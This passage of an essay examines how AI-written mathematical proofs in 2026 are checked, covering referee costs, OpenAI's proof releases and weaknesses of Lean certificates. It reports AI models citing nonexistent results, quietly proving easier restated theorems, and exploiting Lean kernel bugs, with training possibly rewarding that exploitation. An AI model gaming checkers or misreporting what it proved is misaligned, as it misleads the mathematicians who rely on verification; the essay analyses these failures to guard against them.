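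According to the editors' summaries, at least eight of the 22 failed solutions relied for a central step on a source that did not contain the claimed result or did not apply. In one of them, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such statement.

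ChatGPT's solution to the heat equation problem had a subtler flaw. The task was to prove or disprove that the random process has at most one invariant measure, a distribution of states that stays the same over time. ChatGPT's argument needed a certain property to hold from every starting state, but the result it cited for this allows exceptional starting states if their total probability is zero under the known invariant measure. A second invariant measure could be concentrated on those states, so the proof had not ruled it out.

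The editors thought that this error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate", but all three referees recommended rejection. This is stronger evidence that non-specialists will struggle than that specialists will fail. However, if the specialists had missed an equally subtle flaw, the June report could not have included it.

The pattern also makes flaws easier to find, because a referee can start where the writing suddenly becomes brief and check the citations there.

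### Fewer failures in October

First Proof (2026) announced the results of the third batch on 14 October. The ten new problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, up from eight in June. Thirty referees again spent two days grading anonymous solutions, this time from five systems.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. First Proof describes both results as two better than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil passed only six problems in June, but the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved another without a technical fault.

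The other scores appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes a different system's attempt at the same problems. MerLean, from an academic team, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all of its solutions contained major errors.

This time the organisers penalised wrong answers. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and the chance of success is q, the expected score for submitting is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Submitting therefore beats giving no answer only when q is above one half.

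Siege withheld five answers and submitted five, of which three (60%) were correct. Astra answered everything, and 70% of its answers were correct. These samples are tiny, but they give no sign that Siege was good at recognising its own flawed proofs. A system that was good at this would help readers a great deal, because nobody has to check a proof it withholds.

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and the published chart gives averages. An average can hide disagreement about correctness. If one referee gave a solution 1 and another gave it 0, the solution would average 0.5 and count as correct.

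The best systems now write far fewer flawed proofs than they did in the February trial, though the problems, the rules and the amount of computing all changed between rounds. Their citations have also improved substantially, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Checking citations is therefore still a sensible first step in looking for flaws.

### The 722 manuscripts

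First Proof assigned readers to every solution, but nobody had to read OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, came with a complete Lean proof. People or AI checkers would have to examine the proofs of the other 216 or so.

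Accounts differ on who found the sign error behind the three withdrawals. Infobae's article of 10 October credits OpenAI, while another Infobae article, citing Scientific American, credits unnamed experts. If a mathematician found the error by reading the paper, the case is evidence that specialists can still find such flaws, but if OpenAI found it with its own models, the case is evidence that AI checkers can.

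By 10 October, OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. However, according to Infobae, The Conversation reported that some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions. The summaries of the revisions do not separate flaws from small slips, so between 3 and 17 manuscripts had known flaws, or 0.4% to 2.4% of the total.

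The true share is probably higher, because mathematicians could not have read much of the release in four days. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, about 4% of the release. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about those without a Lean version.

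Some of the manuscripts depend on each other, so reading one paper carefully may not be enough. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if a given equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed. A specialist could read all 62 pages, find nothing wrong and still accept a theorem that has not been proved. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he was not surprised that an error had spread across several manuscripts.

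The release covers fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model could not solve. The failed attempts would help in judging the forecast too, since some were presumably flawed proofs that OpenAI's own checks caught. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the release's apparent reliability comes from the model and how much from those checks.

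Assessors sometimes do not review the informal argument at all. In November 2026, a group of assessors released a 1,147-page OpenAI manuscript on quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. A post on a Columbia University mathematics site, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, reports that for one part the group mainly checked that the Lean version matched the prose claims. It calls their assessments of two other parts "highly incomplete". The post also rejects OpenAI's description of one construction as a completion of the Standard Model, because the construction contains no Higgs field. An expert can spot an overstated claim like this without checking the proof, so it is not evidence that experts would find a flaw in the proof itself.

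### Human errors that lasted for years

Specialists have also missed serious errors in human proofs, sometimes for decades. In the early 1990s Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields medal, wrote a paper that became part of the basis for his work on motivic cohomology, which applies ideas from topology to algebraic equations. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. By his own account, Voevodsky did not discover that a key lemma was wrong until 1999–2000, when he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications.

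Other well-known errors lasted longer.

| Claimed result | Published | Error found | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred Kempe: four colours are enough for any map | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | True, with a proof in 1976 |
| Henri Dulac: certain systems of differential equations have finitely many isolated cycles | 1923 | 1981 | 58 | New proofs in the early 1990s |
| Wilhelm Grunwald: an existence theorem in number theory | 1933 | 1948 | 15 | False in some special cases |
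| Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky: a simple algebraic model of spaces | About 1990 | 1998 | About 8 | False |
| Voevodsky: the key lemma | About 1993 | 1999–2000 | 6 or 7 | A weaker lemma was enough |

Grunwald's theorem is a particularly clear case of specialists missing a flaw. In 1942, George Whaples published a different proof, which was also wrong. Six years later, Shianghao Wang found a counterexample, which showed that the original statement was false.

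A counterexample does not always convince a paper's authors. In 1998, Carlos Simpson publicly argued that the result of Kapranov and Voevodsky could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step in their paper. For the next 15 years, until 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right.

These cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because mathematicians remember them for having lasted so long. They do show that a serious flaw can survive years of use by specialists. Voevodsky thought that readers seldom check a technical argument in detail when they trust the author and the argument resembles others known to be correct. First Proof's referees, by contrast, were suspicious because they knew that an AI system had written every solution and that many would be wrong. They were probably more alert than referees are with a respected colleague's paper, or than future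 readers will be if AI-written proofs earn the same trust.

AI-written research proofs have not been common for long enough to produce similar cases. A flaw in a proof from the June batch that took as long to find as Grunwald's would be found in 2041. AI checkers may shorten such delays, as they seem to have done with Masullo's manuscript.

The referees accepted 17 solutions in June and 23 in October. Some of those 40 proofs may contain flaws that every referee missed, but the verdicts cannot show how many, because a proof with a missed flaw gets the same verdict as a correct one. To measure how many flaws specialists miss, somebody would have to give them proofs with known flaws.

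## What checking costs and who can still do it

Thirty specialists spent two days at Harvard judging First Proof's June solutions. At eight hours a day, that is 480 hours of work, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117. Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some of the correct ones were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

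The people who spent those hours already knew the field. The forecast is that checking will take too much work for anyone else to attempt, as it already does for some kinds of proof.

### From olympiad graders to specialists

Anyone with good competition training can grade an olympiad proof, though not quickly. Pandit and colleagues' annotators averaged about two and a half hours per competition solution, including labelling every step. MathArena's reviewers probably needed less time per proof in 2026, because they could start from an AI jury's explanations.

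Experts with doctoral-level training checked the proofs in VerifierBench, but much of the material comes from standard courses, so a large share of working mathematicians could probably have checked them.

Checking solutions to First Proof's research problems required people from the right field. Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's author to suggest qualified referees, and it took several rounds of invitations to confirm three per problem. Each solution, at most 12 pages long, went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it looked. That implies 78 to 117 reports, at roughly four to six hours each if the referees spent both days grading.

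The referees needed years of training in the subject, but they did not have to be famous. One problem concerned von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Its contributor, Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, expected a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in that subfield to prove the result in two or three weeks. Such a student could probably referee a proof too, while a number theorist with a chair at a leading university might have to learn the subject first.

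### Writing a proof and judging one

Human-written proofs usually take far longer to write than to check. Several contributors to the June batch reported how long they had worked on their own solutions, and the costs of the AI attempts are public.

| Problem | Human authors' time | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | UCLA Moonshot Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | $13 | $189 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | $10 | $208 |
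| Heat equation | 4–5 weeks | $11 | $642 |
| Lattices | 4–5 months | $11 | $218 |
| Combinatorial topology | About 3–4 hours | $13 | $480 |

A referee who spends six hours on a proof that took months to write adds very little to its total cost, but if the proof cost $11 to write, the referee's time is nearly the whole cost. If a specialist's time is worth $100 an hour, judging a solution in the June batch cost about $1,200. That is a hundred times the cost of writing one with ChatGPT, and two and a half times the UCLA system's average of $480.

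Spending more on AI systems did not save the referees much work. The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT, but five solutions from each passed. Each passing solution cost $23 from ChatGPT, $531 from ProofCouncil and $960 from the UCLA system. The referees also had to judge the solutions that failed, so they spent about 28 hours for every one that passed.

The person who generates a proof doesn't usually pay for the checking. First Proof gave each referee what Abouzaid and colleagues call "modest research funding", and journals generally pay referees nothing. Someone whose proof cost $12 to generate and has an even chance of being right therefore has little reason to hold it back, even though it may waste more than a day of other people's time if it is wrong.

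### Referee hours for 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release gives a sense of what this means at scale. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The manuscripts average 20 pages.
- Two specialists read each one.
- They read at First Proof's pace, taken as five hours for 12 pages, or 25 minutes a page.
- A full-time referee works 1,600 hours a year.

A report on a 20-page manuscript then takes a little over eight hours, and 722 manuscripts need 1,444 reports. The table also gives a lower and a higher figure. The lower one covers only the main results without a complete Lean proof, about 216, and assumes one manuscript for each. The higher one assumes three referees per manuscript, each reading half as fast.

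| Case | Reports | Hours | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only results without a Lean proof | 432 | 3,600 | 2 |
| Every manuscript | 1,444 | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| Every manuscript, three slower referees | 2,166 | 36,100 | 23 |

The middle figure is probably too low. First Proof's solutions may have been shorter than 12 pages, which would make the true pace slower, and its referees could compare them with the author's own proof. Journal referees also have to assess how important a result is.

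Refereeing the whole release would take 12,000 hours, which 1,444 suitable mathematicians could cover by giving one day each. The difficulty is finding the right person for each paper, and doing it again for the next release. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The 722 manuscripts followed two weeks later. Refereeing a release of that size every month would take about 144,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for 90 specialists.

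Some mathematicians will refuse to check AI-written proofs. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association's 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

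### The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations, to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense without approximations, and that it has a mass gap, which would rule out massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the theory exists. Only a committee of five physicists received the 1,147-page manuscript.

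At 25 minutes a page, one specialist would need about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read the proof. It would probably take much longer, because a reader of page 900 has to remember what the earlier pages established. There are also few people who could check it. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme was very complicated and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

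The committee began with the Lean version instead. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean version's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether it agreed with the informal proof. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the code, which is about a million lines long. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the informal proof.

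The formal proof cut months of reading to about two weeks of checking, but leading experts still did the checking. OpenAI had also needed five weeks to produce the Lean version. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the Columbia University mathematics site, quotes a passage in which the company dates the prose proof to 9 September and the finished formalisation to 16 October.

On 25 November the committee released the manuscript and all the other material it still held, after what Douglas and colleagues describe as a good deal of controversy over their decision to withhold it. The committee marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. It also disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

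Specialists still disagree about the theorem's significance. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, posted on the Columbia site the day after the committee released the Lean code, the official description of the problem excludes "weak-existence", in which a compactness argument shows that some limit exists but establishes little about it. The post's author says OpenAI's proof is of exactly this kind and does not solve the existence half of the prize problem. A non-specialist can compile a million lines of Lean, but doing so won't show them who is right.

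### How mathematicians have responded

Most proposals from mathematicians would make whoever produces a proof do more of the checking. In June, a 16-person working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. The group warns that AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that this puts the review system "under increasing pressure".

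The group asks authors to provide formal proofs where feasible, disclose their tools, and give precise and complete references. Human authors remain solely responsible for whether the arguments are correct. Precise references alone could save referees a lot of time, since several of the failed June solutions cited sources that did not support them. The group also suggests that professional organisations might require a human to describe an AI proof's central arguments, or require outside review before submission.

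Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, according to the *Leiden Declaration*. To disclose it fully in one paper, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich labelled every paragraph as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder, in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, calls this time-consuming and doubts that it will be practical once AI is an everyday tool. Transcripts also give referees more to read, and documenting where a proof came from doesn't show that it is correct.

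Preprint servers do little of this checking. The arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before journals review them, holds submissions for a few days while moderators examine them. The Yang–Mills committee cited this hold as a precedent for its own delay. A reader commenting on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objected that the moderators check only whether a submission is appropriate.

The most detailed demands on AI companies come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. Its nine members are unpaid and cannot make decisions for any company, according to the group's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. They asked mathematicians how labs should release results and received more than 600 replies.

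AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If a lab releases a proof that nobody understands, AGMAI wants the lab to find and cite related work, have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, and formalise it as far as possible. The lab should also publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. Finally, it should help fund efforts to understand the results and let independent non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

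AGMAI asks labs that release many results at once to report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. Readers could then roughly estimate how often a model succeeds on such problems and decide, before opening a paper, how carefully to read it.

None of this is binding, and a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts with complete Lean proofs for fewer than half of the main results. Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that the labs are doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times.

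### Which proofs non-specialists can still check

Non-specialists could not check most research papers before AI either. A topologist, for example, has always had to take most of number theory on trust. Outsiders' inability to check research proofs line by line is therefore decades old and mostly unrelated to AI.

AGMAI describes a norm that authors understand their argument, verify it themselves, and explain it in seminars where colleagues ask questions. Outsiders reading a human-written paper could therefore rely on this earlier checking, though not completely. When a model writes the proof and the person who prompted it cannot follow it, the first reader may also be the first person to check it.

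The change matters most to mathematicians who need a result from another field. They used to look for it in the literature or ask a colleague, who would often become a co-author. Now they can get a proof for about $12, but they may be unable to tell whether it is right. Having two specialists spend five hours each checking it would cost $1,000 at the rate assumed above, and hardly anyone will pay that for a minor lemma.

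A patient mathematician from any field could probably still check some research proofs. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a June problem based on his theorem about paper Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The question had been open for almost 50 years, but his proof uses only undergraduate or perhaps beginning graduate mathematics. His solution to the June problem is also self-contained and uses only elementary geometry. The AI solutions would take longer to check than they should, because none of them included a diagram.

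AI tools may widen this group of proofs. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. AGMAI also thinks language models can easily and substantially improve a first draft, though they may not reach the standard expected of mathematicians. A good explanation can save an outsider weeks of background reading, but it does not show that the proof is right, and an outsider would struggle to notice if it skipped over a gap.

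A formal proof gives outsiders much more to rely on, provided they can read the statement. Someone who knows what the Riemann zeta function is can read two lines of Lean and rely on a proof that no human fully understands. That is better than they could do with most human papers. For Yang–Mills, five physicists had to work out what the formal theorem meant, and outsiders have to trust them much as they would a journal's referees.

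Non-specialists already cannot check long informal proofs in specialised fields, or formal proofs whose statements only specialists can interpret. They can still check short or elementary proofs, and formal proofs of theorems stated in familiar terms. Many of the roughly 216 results that OpenAI released without a complete Lean proof are probably of the specialised kind, and most mathematicians who want to use one of those will have to wait for a specialist to read the proof.

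## What a formal certificate leaves unchecked

A formal proof could spare those mathematicians the wait, but only if it proves the theorem that its author claims. In February 2026, Tao wrote that a Lean formalisation can give "extremely high confidence" in a result if it is used correctly. But he warned that the certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote the code and no Lean expert supervised it.

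Tao warned that the code may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming, and that the formal statement may contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality. Since then, mathematicians have documented a formal proof that differs from the paper it accompanies, and AI models have found bugs in Lean's kernel. Programs can catch some of these failures, but a person who knows the mathematics must still decide whether a formal statement means what it should.

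### Extra axioms and misleading code

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author who declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can derive it in one line, and the kernel will accept the derivation because the conclusion follows from that axiom.

A false axiom can look legitimate. If a proof relies on a published theorem that Mathlib lacks, the author may add the theorem as an axiom instead of formalising its proof, which is reasonable if readers know about it. But models sometimes cite theorems that their sources do not contain, as First Proof's referees found. If a model added such a theorem to Lean as an axiom, the rest of the proof could still compile.

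Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader can quickly detect an unexpected axiom without understanding the proof. Misleading code is harder to spot by eye. Mathematicians routinely create tactics and notation through metaprogramming, which means writing code that generates or changes other Lean code while Lean processes the file. A dishonest author could use it to make a file appear to prove something it does not, so checking the finished proof with separate tools is safer than trusting how the source file looks.

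### A statement that says something else

A model that cannot prove a theorem may rewrite the question and prove an easier version, without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls this kind of bug "particularly insidious". He prefers models that display their reasoning because he can see how they have interpreted his question.

Lean cannot detect that a translator has changed the statement to be proved, because it receives only the translated version. In a simple example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a translator has to state in Lean that there are infinitely many odd numbers, but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong one.

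Anyone who compared the two sentences would notice that slip. A wrong definition is harder to see, because the theorem that uses it can look exactly right. Another example from the same paper, slightly simplified here, starts with this informal passage, in which the natural numbers include 0:

> Let n₀ be the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers x and y. Let r = 1/(n₀ + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

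A model might translate it like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def p (n x y : Int) : Int := x + y - n

def NoRoot (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ x y : Nat, p n x y ≠ 0

noncomputable def n₀ : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | NoRoot n}

noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (n₀ + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`NoRoot n` means that no natural numbers x and y satisfy x + y − n = 0. The expression in curly brackets is the set of all such n, and `sInf` gives its smallest member. The last two lines copy the informal text, and the tactic `ring` proves the equation by multiplying out the brackets.

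The number n₀ does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 solve the equation for every n, which leaves the set empty. The informal passage therefore makes a claim about an undefined number r. But functions in Lean have to return a value, and `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers. So n₀ becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

This equation is harmless because it holds for every number. However, Lean would also accept a proof that n₀ = 0. Translated back into English, that result would be that 0 is the smallest number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, which is false because 0 = 0 + 0.

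A reader could notice the problem without reading the proof of the theorem. One way is to try small values of n and find none in the set. Someone who knows Mathlib would probably be suspicious of `sInf` and ask what happens when the set is empty, just as they would check a division for a zero denominator, since Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. The most reliable method is to ask the author for a Lean proof that the set has a member, which nobody could supply in this case.

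### Whether AI translators can avoid such errors

Bastounis and colleagues generalize this example to argue that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. They replace x + y = n with an arbitrary polynomial equation in n and at least nine other unknowns. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage whenever n₀ does not exist. But no algorithm can decide for every equation whether n₀ exists, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops).

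This result limits a translator that must handle every possible text. But authors usually show that an object exists before they name it, and a translator that cannot find that argument can stop and ask. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers.

A project at Meta gives more practical cause for concern. In the spring of 2026 the company claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Its paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find a single one of these without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry book and reported that the system had proved only results already in Mathlib.

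Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but Bastounis and colleagues note that other AI systems did most of the checking. Lean experts found the errors quickly once they looked. This is one project, and later models may do better, but it suggests that AI checkers can approve wrong formal statements on a large scale, as well as flawed informal proofs.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

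The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that smoothness can break down. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards, growing thinner and faster, until the fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

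According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, reached the result about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, pointed out that OpenAI released the formal proof at the same time as the written one.

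That formal check was nearly all the reassurance available about the written proof. The proof runs to 166 pages, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said it was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians still believed the proof was technically correct. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he did not think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side".

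A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, was in a similar position in August. They had used language models to prove a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had confirmed the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American. The pair then began working through the steps one by one and rewriting them for other researchers.

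There was also some dispute about what OpenAI had proved. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, would settle the official prize problem. OpenAI's system proved C and D, using a smooth outside force on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Whether a flow can break down without an outside force attracts more interest, and that question remains open, according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

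A formal statement can match the official problem but differ from the question many readers have in mind. Compiling the code won't reveal the difference, though a reader who knows the field can see it from the statement alone.

### Where the Lean proof departs from the paper

OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalisations of the results in the paper. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues reported that the code does not correspond to the paper. They took individual results from the paper, found the closest theorems in the Lean code, and compared the statements and the arguments. They did this by hand and also questioned GPT-6 Astra.

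One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which shows that for a smooth function F on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, there is a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The paper claims that bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of φ, but the Lean version requires bounds on the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers. Three factors then determine how much each wave contributes to the bound:

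- Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F limit the size of the wave to about 1/|k|^(m+4).
- Solving for φ can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of φ enlarges it by a further factor of about |k|^m.

Their product is about 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies at distance about R from zero is proportional to R, so the total behaves like the sum of R/R³, or 1/R², which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/R, which is infinite. The Lean proof instead uses terms of about 1/|k|⁴, which also have a finite sum but require an extra derivative.

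The paper's estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. It may well be correct, and the calculation above supports it, but OpenAI's code contains no formal proof of it.

The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions to the same flow problem must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities in a large region. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean bound. The Lean proof also uses a simpler estimate in place of a published theorem that the paper relies on.

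The team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch after about three minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma or bound to examine. Still, at that rate, a model could check every lemma in a 166-page paper for mismatches within a few hours, and a person could then examine the ones it reported.

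OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports. According to Hindustan Times, the company says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem. "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," he says in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026). "Nor do we say that it is correct."

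### Why a translator changes the argument

A typical system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward the system for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

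Such substitutions matter because mathematicians reuse a paper's lemmas, estimates and methods as well as its main theorems. Anyone who cites the four-derivative bound from OpenAI's paper is relying on the paper alone. Readers may also be less careful with a paper if they think Lean has checked it. "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review," Fabian Circelli, one of the study's authors, says in Reed's article.

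Authors could reduce the problem by linking every numbered result in a paper to a Lean theorem. If each result matched its theorem, every numbered result would be true, even if the prose between the results contained mistakes. Comparing the statements would take much less work than comparing the arguments. Alternatively, a model could write the paper by translating the finished Lean proof into English, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would then have to check that translation too.

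### Bugs in Lean and how users guard against them

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Boldt reports that language models have found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, and have used them to construct defective proofs that the checkers accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published an analysis of one kernel bug on 1 August 2026.

Soundness bugs are a greater concern when AI systems write the proofs. A person formalising a theorem is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a model that makes thousands of attempts might. If its developers reward it for every proof that Lean accepts, training may reinforce exploiting the bug.

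One defence is to check the proof with several independent kernels, as the volunteers did with the Riemann hypothesis proof. A proof that depends on a bug in one kernel should fail in the others unless they share the bug, which could happen if their developers copied the same design or worked from the same mistaken description of Lean's rules.

If a kernel has its own correctness proof, as con-leche does, people no longer need to search its code for bugs. They still have to trust the description of what the kernel is supposed to do, the consistency of set theory, and the computer that runs the kernel.

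Neither defence helps if the author has proved the wrong theorem. To guard against that, someone other than the author has to write the intended statement in a separate file, as the volunteers also did for the Riemann hypothesis. This should defeat most attempts to disguise code too, because readers can read that file instead of the author's.

A soundness bug is also easier to recover from than a referee's mistake. After developers repair the kernel, anyone can recheck the old proofs and see which ones fail. This is quick, since even the Riemann hypothesis proof takes only minutes. But when mathematicians learn that a referee was careless, they have to find the consequences by reading. Boldt acknowledges the risks from bugs and misformalisation but still considers a formal proof easier to check, and much more likely to be correct, than a long, complicated and new informal argument.

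### How much is left to read

With these defences in place, people only have to read the trusted statement and the definitions it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant a two-line statement and some definitions that experts had already vetted.

The time saved could be large even for less convenient theorems. Suppose each of the 372 main results in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean proof, and that understanding each formal statement meant reading one page of definitions. If two specialists each spent two hours on every page, they would need about 1,500 hours in total, though both the page and the two hours are guesses. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the usual way would take about 12,000 hours by the earlier estimate.

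But 1,500 hours is still a lot of specialist time. The list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said just going through it was overwhelming, according to Infobae. Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, which would at least have let people know where they might need to read only the statement.

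The amount a person has to read can also grow with the mathematics. The best evidence comes from software, where engineers have used proof assistants for years to show that programs behave as intended. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes one example, CompCert, in an account of his career in the field. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates other programs into code a computer can run. Its formal development has 42,000 lines, of which 32,000 are the correctness proof. About 4,000 lines, far more than a page, describe what programs mean in the languages involved, and a reader has to trust at least some of these to know what the proof establishes.

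Donaldson also cites a study of large software proofs which suggests that a proof's size grows with the square of its statement's size. If mathematics followed the same rule, a proof 100 times as long would have a statement only 10 times as long. Individual theorems can depart far from any such rule, as the Riemann hypothesis does, but the comparison suggests that the amount people must read grows more slowly than the proofs do.

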